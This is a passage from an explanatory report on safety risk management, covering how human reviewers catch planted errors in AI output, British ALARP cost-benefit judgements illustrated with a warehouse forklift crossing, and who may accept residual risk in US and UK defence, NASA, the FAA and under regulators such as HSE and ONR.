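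If the doctors had caught and corrected every planted error, the scores should have been about equal. The trial was small and used written cases, and the difference in scores doesn't measure what share of the errors the doctors caught. The result still casts doubt on closing a hazard with "a trained professional will review the output", because the doctors were trained professionals.

The design of the review also affects whether people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, another 2025 experiment, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A busy reviewer has a reason to accept an answer if rejecting it takes five minutes and accepting it takes one click. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

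A deployer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by slipping known errors into their normal work. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, the deployer has some basis for claiming a tenfold reduction in errors in the outputs they review, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The deployer would need to keep planting errors, because reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

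## How is an ALARP judgement made and recorded for a single hazard?

The pump's closing entry has a row for why the company stopped reducing the risk when it did. In British workplaces, the usual reason is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The pump faces a different test in the EU, where medical-device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and makes no explicit allowance for cost. A better example of ALARP is therefore a hazard in the company's British warehouse, where forklift trucks cross a walkway and could kill the packer who uses it.

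### Where the test comes from

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when rock fell from its side and killed him. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an encyclopedia article on the court case that followed, the side was hard fireclay with a slippery flaw, and no timber supported it. Some of the Coal Board's roads were sound without support, but timber already held up half of this section, and making the rest safe would have cost little compared with the danger.

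The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of underground roads secure. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, explains that an owner in breach could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. The Court of Appeal considered what those words meant in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner meets the burden of proof by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The court also held that cost should count for less as the risk rises.

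The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this definition in *ALARP "at a glance"*. An owner therefore has to install a control even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and can refuse only if it costs far more.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gives every employer a general duty to protect employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as meaning the same as ALARP. Under section 40 of the Act, an employer facing prosecution must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. If a truck kills the packer, the company will need evidence of what it considered beforehand, and the hazard log is the obvious place to look.

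Some British duties require what is "practicable" rather than "reasonably practicable". DE&S's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence's procurement body, explains that this standard is stricter. The duty holder must do whatever current knowledge and invention allow, regardless of cost.

### The limits on either side

The calculation applies to risks in the middle of the three tolerability bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives figures for the boundaries, as one person's chance of death in a year:

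| Person at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. These figures are guidelines, not law, but the consultants Burnup and Smith say industry widely uses the document to set its boundaries.

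The figures remain current. HSE still publishes the document and updated its page in July 2024. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers said they would not change the framework or its numerical boundaries. They asked an expert panel to examine how the nuclear industry applies them and to report by June 2026. One proposal before the panel was that the nuclear regulator should treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are compelling reasons not to.

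Suppose the company estimates that a truck has one chance in 10,000 of killing the packer in any year. For a worker, that risk is in the middle band, so the work may continue only if the risk is ALARP. If the walkway were open to the public, the same risk would be at the upper limit.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a risk above the limit is unacceptable even if it is ALARP, meaning nothing more can reasonably be done to reduce it, unless there are exceptional reasons for the activity. The team may have to redesign the system or require it to do less.

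### From a list of controls to a decision

The company begins by listing everything else it could do about the crossing, including options it expects to reject. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Management* (2026), its current code for munitions, says that a team claiming ALARP should show that it searched systematically for further controls. Without such a search, a company may estimate the cost of only those options somebody has already decided to buy.

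Next the company checks recognised good practice. For a forklift crossing this would include barriers, a marked crossing place and a speed limit, which the company installs without doing any calculation. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* doesn't allow a duty holder to use a calculation to argue against good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably at least as effective. However, common practice in an industry is not always good practice. The defence procedure warns that a universal practice may still leave a particular risk too high, and that new technology can raise the standard.

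Say that the figure of one in 10,000 already takes the barriers, crossing and speed limit into account. Two further controls would each halve it for the next 20 years. One is a gate that locks while a truck is near, for £15,000. The other is automatic braking on the trucks, for £50,000. The company has to put a value on the safety they would add:

benefit = fall in yearly probability of death × years × value of preventing a death

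At an illustrative £2 million a death, the benefit of either control is

0.00005 × 20 × £2,000,000 = £2,000

The £2 million corresponds to being willing to spend £200 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of death for any person, not to what the packer's life is worth.

The company then divides each control's cost by its benefit and compares the result with the *disproportion factor*, which is how many times the cost may exceed the benefit before the company can refuse the control. With a factor of ten, the company must spend up to £20,000 on a control whose safety benefit is valued at £2,000. It must therefore buy the gate, which costs 7.5 times its benefit, but on these figures it need not buy the braking, which costs 25 times its benefit.

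### What goes into the sum

Under HSE's rules, the company may count the cost of installation, training, extra maintenance and any production it loses only because of the work. It may not count costs that fall on other people, or the price of a deluxe gate when a plain one would do. If the gate would also save £3,000 in damage to trucks, the company must subtract that from the cost. If a control is too expensive only because of lost production, the company must show that fitting it during a planned shutdown wouldn't change that conclusion.

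Benefits must include preventing injuries as well as deaths, among the public as well as workers. Suppose a truck permanently disables somebody at the crossing once in 2,000 years. HSE valued such an injury at £207,200 in 2003, so halving that risk for 20 years would add about £1,000 to the gate's benefit.

Discounting can also change whether a company must adopt a control. Under HSE's 2003 figures, a duty holder discounts future safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year and future costs by at least 3.5%. A third control has the same £2,000 benefit from deaths prevented and costs £1,100 a year. Without discounting, it costs £22,000 over 20 years, which is above the £20,000 limit. Discounting reduces the cost to about £15,600 and the limit to about £17,200, so the company has to adopt the control.

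The company can justify refusing the automatic braking because it is going to fit the gate. Once the gate is fitted, the braking could remove only half of the remaining risk. Including injuries, that reduction would be worth about £1,500, and the braking would cost 33 times as much. The refusal holds even if the true benefit is three times higher. Without the gate, the case for refusal would be weaker, because the cost exceeds the limit by a factor of only 2.5. HSE notes that the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and an excess smaller than the uncertainty is not a compelling reason to refuse unless the company has used the extreme values.

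### HSE's own example

The checklist uses the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

| Harm prevented | People | Value each (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
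| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE thinks a factor above ten is unlikely here, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the explosion. That seems little to prevent 20 deaths because the explosion has only a one in 4,000 chance of happening during the life of the plant. The result therefore depends heavily on an estimate of that chance, which nobody can check by watching the plant over its lifetime.

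The figure used for the value of preventing a death is also more than 20 years old. The Department for Transport publishes new figures every year, and a company making this judgement today should use the latest. If preventing a death were valued at £2 million and the injury values stayed the same, the plant's limit would rise to about £126,000.

HSE describes disproportion factors from 1 upwards, rising with the size of the risk, but doesn't prescribe one. The duty holder has to justify the factor it uses. In the chemical example, the company would have to defend any factor below ten. According to slides from UKOPA (2006), an association of British pipeline operators, the factor is "rarely" above about 30.

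### A record that somebody else can check

The UK Ministry of Defence requires its project teams to record the information they used, their approach, the people they consulted, each risk estimate and the justification for each conclusion. DE&S adds, for teams that keep equipment in service while a permanent fix is under way, that every option must go into the hazard log. For the warehouse, the main record might look like this:

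| Part of the record | Forklift crossing |
|---|---|
| Hazard and accident | Trucks cross the walkway; a truck hits and kills the packer |
| Risk now | Death: 1 in 10,000 a year. Permanent injury: 1 in 2,000 a year. Based on six years of near-miss reports and national accident data |
| Band | Tolerable for a worker, if ALARP |
| Good practice | Barriers, marked crossing and speed limit in place; inspected 3 March |
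| Values used | 20 years; £2 million a death; £207,200 a permanent injury; factor of ten |
| People consulted | Packers, drivers, truck supplier |
| Uncertainty | Refusals still hold if the benefits are three times higher |
| Risk after the gate | Death: 1 in 20,000 a year |
| Outstanding action | Warehouse manager to fit and test the gate by 30 June |
| Reasons to look again | Braking falls below £15,000; more people use the walkway |
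| Judgement made by | Name, title and date |

A second table gives the reason for each decision:

| Further control | Benefit | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the packing line so nobody crosses | £6,000 | £400,000 | 67 | Reject: cost grossly disproportionate |
| Gate that locks while a truck is near | £3,000 | £15,000 | 5 | Adopt |
| Automatic braking, in addition to the gate | £1,500 | £50,000 | 33 | Reject: cost grossly disproportionate |
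| Horn at the crossing | None shown | £500 | – | Reject: packers stopped noticing it during a two-week trial |

The ministry accepts a brief explanation where the choice is clear, so one line in the record is enough for the horn. A close decision needs a fuller explanation.

An entry that reads "Risk is ALARP, no further action" doesn't show whether anybody considered a gate, what it would have cost or how likely a death was. It also leaves out good practice and the name of anybody who could explain the decision. If the price of automatic braking halves next year, nobody will know whether that changes the decision. After an accident, the company would have to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more, and this entry wouldn't help. "Further controls rejected on cost grounds" is hardly better, because it leaves out both the controls and the costs.

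### A small budget is not a reason

In a third kind of bad entry, the team claims that the risk is ALARP because the project has no money left. The UK Ministry of Defence forbids its teams from citing the project's budget limits to justify accepting a risk as ALARP, and from counting affordability as a cost.

Whether the gate is reasonable depends on its £15,000 cost, not on whether the warehouse manager has £1 million or £5,000 to spend. Otherwise, a company could lower its safety duties by giving its managers less money. When a defence team can't control a risk within its resources and the military still needs the equipment, DE&S requires the team to refer the decision up to someone with the authority to accept or reject the risk.

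The ministry allows teams to consider how long a system will stay in use. If the warehouse will close in five years, the gate's benefit from preventing deaths falls from £2,000 to £500, and the company could refuse to spend £15,000 on it. If the company later decides to keep the warehouse open, it has to redo the calculation.

Under the military exception, a defence team can declare a risk ALARP before it has finished the permanent fix. DE&S requires a fully costed programme for the remaining work, with interim measures until it is done. If the team misses its dates, particularly for financial reasons, the risk no longer counts as ALARP.

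### Objections and how far the replies go

The disproportion factor has no fixed value, which critics can fairly object to. Counting deaths alone, the company would not have to buy either the gate or the braking at a factor of three. At a factor of ten it would have to buy the gate, and at 30 it would have to buy the braking too if that were the only control on offer. DE&S found no authoritative guidance from the courts on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. The test itself is also in some doubt. Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, cites a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court that called it "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law.

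The usual reply is that no single factor would suit both a sprained wrist and an explosion, which justifies a range but doesn't help a manager choose a number within it. Companies could at least set their factors for each level of risk before they see any prices, so that nobody picks a factor to get the answer they want. Parliament may settle part of the question. In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton proposed replacing the test. The government responded in March 2026 with a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers and finalise any changes before the end of the year.

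The taskforce complained that ALARP is too demanding. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the taskforce's report as saying that the principle sometimes works as "a ratchet", pushing risks ever lower for negligible benefit. The government's example is the nuclear regulator's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. This comparison shows that the dose is small, but the ALARP test depends on what it would cost to reduce it, which the comparison doesn't show. In principle, the test already allows a duty holder to refuse a safety upgrade that is very expensive and prevents almost no harm, though the duty holder may be reluctant to argue with its regulator.

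The probabilities are often guesses, so multiplying them by £2 million gives a result that is just as uncertain. HSE's answer to this is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs to see whether the decision changes. The company may not know whether the chance of a death at the crossing is one in 10,000 or one in 7,000. But with the gate fitted, automatic braking is worth buying only if the original risks were more than three times as high as the company thought, and its drivers and packers can probably say whether that is plausible. Nobody has that kind of experience with a very rare accident like the explosion, so sensitivity analysis helps much less there.

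A company that wants to refuse a control can also skew the calculation by inflating the cost, leaving out injuries or choosing the order in which it considers the options. Suppose a £30,000 footbridge would have removed all the risk at the crossing. Counting only deaths, that benefit would have been worth £4,000. With a factor of ten, the spending limit would have been £40,000, so the company would have had to build the bridge. If the company buys the £15,000 gate first, the bridge adds only £2,000 of benefit. The limit drops to £20,000, and the company can refuse the bridge. It should therefore compare all the options from the same starting risk before it buys any.

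HSE's rules on costs and benefits make some of these tricks harder, and an independent reviewer can catch others if the record shows the working. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis isn't enough by itself to make an ALARP case, and can't justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers to use this analysis to rank options, and notes that organisations have often spent considerably more than the standard value of a life when a control was already common elsewhere or had other benefits. It also warns teams against moving the tolerability limits when a system fails to meet them.

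ALARP judgements are hardest for new technology, because there may be no good practice to follow. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* states that HSE's ALARP guidance is meant for such unusual work and for places where a disaster is possible. The UK Ministry of Defence expects most military systems to lack good practice to follow as well, and tells teams to analyse the design for further controls instead. Its munitions code recommends worst-case assumptions where information is inadequate.

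This is sensible, but it can make the calculation useless. If the yearly chance of a death could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in a million, a control that halves it for 20 years is worth between £20 and £200,000. On the worst case, with a factor of ten, the company would have to spend up to £2 million. It would do better to spend some of that on tests or a limited trial to narrow the range, which is particularly wide for developers of AI models.

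## Who may accept residual risk at each level of severity?

Once engineers judge that further controls would cost too much, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. In the infusion pump's log, an executive with the authority to accept a Medium risk signed for it. A Serious risk would have needed a different signature. Large safety organisations usually decide in advance which official or committee may accept each level of risk.

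### The American ladder

MIL-STD-882E defines the four risk levels but leaves it to the Pentagon's 5000-series instructions to name the officials who may accept them. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), numbered DoDI 5000.88, now contains the ladder:

| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the user representative concur first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive or Defense Acquisition Executive | Yes |
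| Serious | Program Executive Officer level | Yes |
| Medium | Programme manager | No |
| Low | Programme manager | No |

A programme manager runs one project, such as a new helicopter. A Program Executive Officer oversees a group of related projects, and a Component Acquisition Executive oversees equipment purchases for a whole service, such as the Army. The Defense Acquisition Executive does so for the entire department. When several services share a programme, the lead service has the authority to accept risk.

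The *user representative* speaks for the people who will operate and maintain the equipment. Forbes (2015), in the Air Force talk *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, explains that users need a say because they, unlike the officials buying the equipment, will be exposed to the risk. The representative must also be a peer of the person accepting the risk. If that person is a general, the representative must be one too, because a captain would probably find it hard to refuse a general.

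Gill calls the representative's concurrence a recommendation, while Forbes says that users can prevent acceptance by withholding it. These descriptions are compatible because the official can't accept a High or Serious risk until the representative agrees, but can reject the risk even if the representative agrees to it.

The rules on who may accept each level of risk used to be in another instruction, DoDI 5000.02. DAU's *MIL-STD-882E, DoD Standard Practice for System Safety, 2012* (2012), a page from the Pentagon's acquisition university, still refers readers to it. The department moved the engineering rules into 5000.88 in November 2020 and doesn't seem to have changed them since. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official index under the department's new name, includes instructions from August 2026 and lists 5000.88 with its original date and no amendments.

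DeLuca and Vega said in 2024 that the Air Force would prepare the next edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882F, if the working group recommended a revision and the department's standardisation council approved. The department doesn't appear to have published that edition. A new edition wouldn't necessarily change who accepts risk at each level, because the instruction assigns that authority.

The title "program executive officer" is already out of date in the Air Force. According to Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the program executive offices. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) dates the Air Force's change to 4 July 2026 and treats the two titles as synonyms in the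 service's process guide until the policies are updated. An Air Force programme should therefore presumably take a Serious risk to the portfolio acquisition executive.

### Acceptance before exposure

Rodriguez points out that the previous edition of the standard, 882D, required acceptance at only one point, after a programme had done all it could to reduce the risk. But people are exposed to a system long before then. Test pilots fly prototypes, and mechanics work on them, while engineers are still designing some of the controls.

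A Pentagon memo of 7 March 2007 closed this gap by introducing two rules. Officials must accept a risk before exposing anyone to it, and the user representative must formally concur when the risk is High or Serious. *Overview of Draft MIL-STD-882D w/CHANGE 1* (Smith and Forbes, 2009) describes the memo as one of several policies that followed a 2003 order from the Secretary of Defense to reduce preventable accidents. The Department of Defense made both rules part of DoDI 5000.02 in December 2008.

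The term "residual risk" didn't fit the new policy. If a pilot is going to fly an unfinished aircraft, an official has to accept the risk as it stands on the day of the flight, before most of the planned reductions have been made. Therefore, 882E replaced the term with "event risk" and "target risk", and defined both.

### Why one hazard can need several acceptances

According to Gill, an acceptance is valid only for a given system configuration, method of operation and environment. One acceptance can cover a series of tests if none of these changes.

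Suppose the US Army buys the infusion pump for its field hospitals. The over-delivery hazard might need four acceptances:

| Event | Pump | Rating | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline trial on healthy volunteers | Old drive, no flow monitor | 4C, Low | Programme manager |
| Painkiller trial in one field hospital | Old drive, flow monitor | 1D, Serious | Program Executive Officer, if the user representative concurs |
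| Issue to all field hospitals | New drive, flow monitor | 1E, Medium | Programme manager |
| Continued use after engineers find a software error | Same pump, corrected estimate | 1D, Serious | Program Executive Officer, if the user representative concurs |

A single signature at the third step would not have covered the patients in the painkiller trial, whose risk per hour on the pump was ten times that of patients who used the finished version. The fourth acceptance is necessary, even though the pump is unchanged, because the risk was wrongly rated Medium when the programme manager accepted it.

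When equipment goes into service, officials must accept each risk at its current level, even if the programme hopes to lower it later. If the Army had issued the pump with the old drive and promised to replace the drive later, the rating would have been Serious.

### A new High risk in a fleet already flying

Accepting risk before exposure works well for a test that hasn't started. It is much harder when 200 aircraft are already in service and an engineer discovers that a part can crack and cause a crash. Read literally, the policy requires either that the Component Acquisition Executive accept the risk at once or that the whole fleet stop flying, which Forbes called an impossible situation.

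The Air Force introduced a compromise in September 2015. A programme manager who finds an unaccepted High risk has 24 hours to notify the Component Acquisition Executive and the commander who represents the users. The notice automatically creates an interim acceptance, usually for several days, unless either of them objects. During that time the manager warns the units and looks for quick precautions, such as a change in procedure. The manager must then ask for a longer acceptance while engineers work out whether a permanent fix is possible and what it would cost. If there is no fix, the officials can accept the risk for the rest of the system's life.

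This is practical, but it weakens the rule. A programme manager has no authority to accept a High risk, yet the manager's notice starts an acceptance and sets its length. If the two senior officers don't read the notice for three days, the aircraft keep flying with a risk that nobody with the authority to accept it has considered. Requiring a short reply from each officer would take little effort.

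The programme manager can instead recommend grounding the aircraft. The Component Acquisition Executive then has 24 hours to tell the commanders whether to expect support for grounding. If either the executive or the user representative refuses to accept the risk, each commander whose units fly the aircraft must decide whether to ground them or accept the risk and keep flying. The programme manager, the executive and the user representative cannot ground the fleet themselves.

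### Committees and duty holders in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Form SMP09/G/01 Management Level for Acceptance of Risk* (2007) based its ladder on the tolerability bands and on whether the risk was ALARP:

| Band | If ALARP | If not ALARP | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless there are exceptional reasons for the activity | Unacceptable | Two-star officers for the project's budget holder and the equipment's user, by explicit agreement |
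| Tolerable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Project Safety Committee |
| Broadly acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, but reduce it where reasonably practicable | Normal project reviews |

The agreement of a two-star officer (a major general or equivalent) had to be in writing, state the circumstances in which people could run the risk, and explain why. A project leader could also split the tolerable band and refer risks in the upper part to a more senior committee.

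The American definition of acceptable risk is a risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. A British committee had less freedom, because it couldn't accept a tolerable risk while a reasonably practicable control was still available. However, the American hierarchy makes one named official responsible for each decision, whereas committee members may not feel individually responsible for what they decided together.

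The ministry archived the form in 2015. The current procedure, the Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022), requires review at the "appropriate management level" and contains no table. Each project agrees its own process early on and writes it into its safety plan, and ships, aircraft and munitions have separate processes. This probably suits a department that buys such varied equipment, but an outsider has to find the project's plan to learn who may accept which risks. The procedure's one firm limit is that only a duty holder can accept a risk that the team can't show is tolerable and ALARP.

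Duty holders are named people who answer personally for risks to life in military activities. The ministry created the role for aviation after the official review of the Nimrod crash, then extended it to the rest of defence. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2024), there are three levels:

- The Senior Duty Holder is the most senior leader of a defence organisation, such as the head of the Royal Navy.
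- Operating Duty Holders come next, and the Senior Duty Holder sets how much risk they can hold.
- Delivery Duty Holders are closest to the activity and hold the least risk.

Each duty holder receives a letter of appointment and has direct access to the duty holder above. A duty holder who can't make a risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) must pass it up. If the Senior Duty Holder can't do it either, he or she can stop the activity and refer the matter to the Secretary of State for Defence.

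Duty holders run the activity, whereas the American officials buy the equipment. The ministry's procurement body has to give duty holders evidence that an aircraft is safe to operate, but the duty holders answer for flying it. This avoids the American arrangement, where one official accepts the risk and another decides whether the aircraft flies. However, duty holders inherit the design and may have little say in fixing it.

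### Consent at NASA and acceptance at the FAA

NASA's programme-management rules, NPR 7120.5, split decisions about human safety among three parties. A technical authority independent of the programme must agree that the risk is acceptable on its technical merits. The people who will take the risk, or an official spokesperson and their supervisors, must formally consent to it. The programme manager must then formally accept it.

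The American defence rules have no step that asks individual soldiers to consent to a risk. A general can concur on behalf of thousands of users, most of whom will never hear about the hazard. NASA can ask astronauts for their consent because a crew is small, well informed and able to refuse. But an astronaut who turns down a flight may wait years for another, which puts some pressure on them to consent.

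The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control and regulates civil aviation. Under its safety risk management policy, Order 8040.4, analysts assess a risk and a manager at a level suited to it decides whether to accept it. The managers accept these risks without consulting the passengers who will bear them.

### Senior officers and technical evidence

On all these ladders, larger risks go to more senior people. This makes sense because a senior official has more money to spend on a fix and can compare the fix with other uses of that money. Handling smaller risks at lower levels also leaves senior officials time for the decisions that matter most.

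But seniority doesn't help anyone judge a failure calculation. Suppose an executive has half an hour for the pump and sees "1D, Serious" on a slide. If the flow monitor and the drive shared a power supply, the estimated probability of failure would be too low, but the executive has no reason to ask about that, and the programme's staff may not have thought of it.

The Ministry of Defence deals with this partly through training. Duty holders must have suitable qualifications and experience, and those in post for more than three months should hold a certificate from an approved course. The ministry also says that duty holding is "not rank related", though its Senior Duty Holders are by definition the most senior people. Even when a course has taught duty holders which questions to ask, someone else still has to check the answers they receive.

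For technical reviews in general, the Department of Defense has independent reviewers report directly to the Component Acquisition Executive, who must approve the members to keep out anyone under the programme office's influence. An executive about to accept a High risk should want similarly independent reviewers to examine the hazard log.

### A programme manager judged on schedule

Programme managers accept Medium and Low risks, and they also control the budget for reducing them. There is a good argument for giving both responsibilities to the manager, who can weigh a risk against the money and time needed to reduce it. A safety official who could refuse a risk without paying for the fix or explaining the delay might refuse far too many.

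The manager bears the burden of the fix but isn't exposed to the danger. Suppose a further control for the pump would take four months, and the manager's next promotion depends on delivering by June. The manager can accept the risk with only their own signature. The user representative takes part in the process but doesn't have to concur, even though the possible harm from a Medium risk can include death.

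The manager's staff also produce the rating that determines who must accept the risk. If one pump in 900,000 is expected to cause a death during its life, the risk is Serious; at one in 1.1 million, it is Medium. No test of the pump could distinguish these rates, but a senior official must accept the first risk, with the users' agreement, while the manager can accept the second. Somebody outside the programme should check any rating that falls just below a boundary.

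The manager has to report risks and acceptance decisions at technical reviews, which gives others some chance to object. However, programme reviews and decisions to put equipment into service have to cover only High and Serious risks. Pressure on schedules may also be growing. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* describes the current reforms as a move from a process based on compliance to one that prioritises speed of delivery. That priority needn't make safety decisions worse, but it makes a four-month delay harder to justify.

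In principle, the person who accepts a risk should also be able to stop the work if the risk turns out to be worse than expected. British duty holders generally can, although they may be unable to stop operations essential to the mission. The ministry wants their budgets to match their responsibilities, and where that isn't possible, the Senior Duty Holder must make sure they have enough influence to get the risk reduced. In the American system, an official who regrets accepting a risk to a fleet can only recommend grounding it. That official should at least set an end date for the acceptance, so that the aircraft can't keep flying under it indefinitely.

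### People with no representative

A user representative can speak for a pilot or a mechanic because a command is responsible for them. Forbes lists air shows among the events that need risk acceptance. For such an event, the representative is the command or agency responsible for the people exposed to the risk. Spectators have no such representative unless the command that organises the show also speaks for them, and that command has an interest in the show going ahead.

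NASA's approach doesn't solve this either, since nobody can get consent from everyone who lives under a flight path. A limit set in advance is more useful, such as the Health and Safety Executive's upper limit for the public, which is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. It protects people who weren't consulted, but only from the worst risks. For risks below the limit, someone still has to argue for spending money on their safety, and an outside regulator may be the only one with a reason to.

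A representative can also represent people poorly. The general who speaks for the pilots wants them to be safe but also wants the new aircraft, and a pilot might weigh the two differently.

### Engineers who advise but do not accept

Under these ladders, managers and commanders accept residual risk because the decision involves more than engineering. For example, whether a rescue helicopter should fly with a known fault depends on who needs rescuing, and the engineer who measured the fault has no special knowledge of that.

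In practice, engineers' choices in rating a risk can determine who may accept it before a manager sees it. Rating the untreated pump by the hour instead of over its working life is enough to move the decision from the Component Acquisition Executive to the programme manager. The official who signs should therefore see the unit of exposure and the main assumptions beside the rating.

Managers can also ignore good advice. Under the American instruction, the lead systems engineer, who documents that the right official has accepted each risk, works for the programme manager, so an engineer who thinks the manager is wrong has to object to their own boss. The Ministry of Defence requires its teams to record specialist advice and review it in committee. If they don't follow independent advice, the executive responsible for safety must inform the project's senior owner. NASA goes further by not letting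 a programme manager accept a risk to human safety unless the technical authority concurs. Engineers can therefore block the decision, but it remains the manager's to make, and disagreements between the two cause some delay.

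## Should a regulator approve the residual risk, or the organisation that creates it?

In defence, the people who accept residual risk usually work for the organisation that wants the equipment. An outside body could decide instead, as happens to some extent with oil platforms, reactors and airliners. What its approval means depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Example | What the outside body decides before use | What it can do afterwards |
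|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | British warehouse | Nothing | Inspect, order improvements, prosecute |
| Safety case or site licence | North Sea oil platform, nuclear power station | Whether this operator has shown that it can run this installation safely | Inspect, withhold further permissions, prosecute |
| Product certification | Airliner, heart valve | Whether the product meets set requirements | Suspend or withdraw the certificate |
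| Self-certification | American car | Nothing | Test cars, investigate, order a recall |

### Workplaces that need no approval

Nobody in government approves the warehouse company's decision to buy the gate and refuse the automatic braking. HSE explains that, under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, whoever creates a risk is legally responsible for controlling it and can generally choose how. Local councils usually inspect warehouses. If no inspector visits, the first outsider to examine the company's reasoning may be a prosecutor after a fatal truck accident.

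Approving every workplace in advance would take a very large number of inspectors, who would spend most of their time on minor risks. Britain therefore requires prior approval only for certain activities that involve significant hazard, risk or public concern, such as those where one event could kill many people. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* lists the forms of permission, which include consents, licences and the acceptance of a safety case. Stripping asbestos, for example, needs a licence.

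### What a regulator accepts in a safety case

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, Britain required operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation, showing that they managed safety adequately and had made the risks from major accidents ALARP. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case. At first HSE alone decided whether to accept a case, but the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* give that decision to HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly.

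The operator writes the safety case and HSE's specialists look for weaknesses in it. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by March 1995 the specialists had sent operators 13 notes about problems that had to be resolved before acceptance and 575 about problems that might prevent it. Operators responded with changes that included installing new equipment and improving fire protection on escape routes.

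Acceptance also makes the operator's commitments legally binding. In the seminar paper *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), an offshore safety official, explains that running an installation differently from its accepted case is an offence. If the case relies on a weekly test of the fire pumps, the operator must carry it out.

When the regulator accepts a safety case, it has judged that the analysis is reasonable and that the controls could work. The operator still has the duty to make them work and keep the risk ALARP. Many offshore workers misunderstood this. In a survey of 1,102 of them for HSE's evaluation, more than one in five thought HSE produced the safety cases.

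Nuclear licensing in Great Britain, run by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), separates the two roles in a similar way. Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant must first satisfy itself that it is ready to hold a licence, and confirm this to be so. The licensee is then responsible for meeting every legal requirement on the site. A standard licence condition requires it to put suitably qualified people in charge of any operation that may affect safety, which ONR describes as a way to keep the licensee in control of daily activities.

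The licence alone doesn't allow the company to start up a reactor. ONR sets *hold points*, stages that the company may not pass without permission. These typically include pouring the first structural concrete, bringing in nuclear fuel and starting the first chain reaction. At each one, the company normally submits a safety case for the next step. ONR can then object to a design mistake before the company pours the concrete, after which the mistake would be expensive to correct.

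Hold points differ in legal force. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) explains that ONR can impose one through the licence conditions, which makes ignoring it a crime. More often, ONR uses powers that the company has written into its own procedures. Those powers have no statutory basis, but if the company disregards them, ONR can fall back on the licence conditions.

### Certificates for products

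A manufacturer needs a *type certificate* before airlines can put a new aircraft design into ordinary service. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, and the aviation authority must find that it does. One requirement for large airliners is that any failure that would cause a catastrophe be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours.

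The regulator therefore accepts a level of risk when it writes the requirement, before anybody designs the aircraft. The engineers who certify a design decide whether it meets that level. They don't decide whether one in a billion is low enough, or whether a further control would be worth its cost. The certificate covers only the design, so the airline still has to maintain the aircraft and train its pilots.

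High-risk medical devices need approval too. A notified body certifies them in the European Union, while in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether there is reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective.

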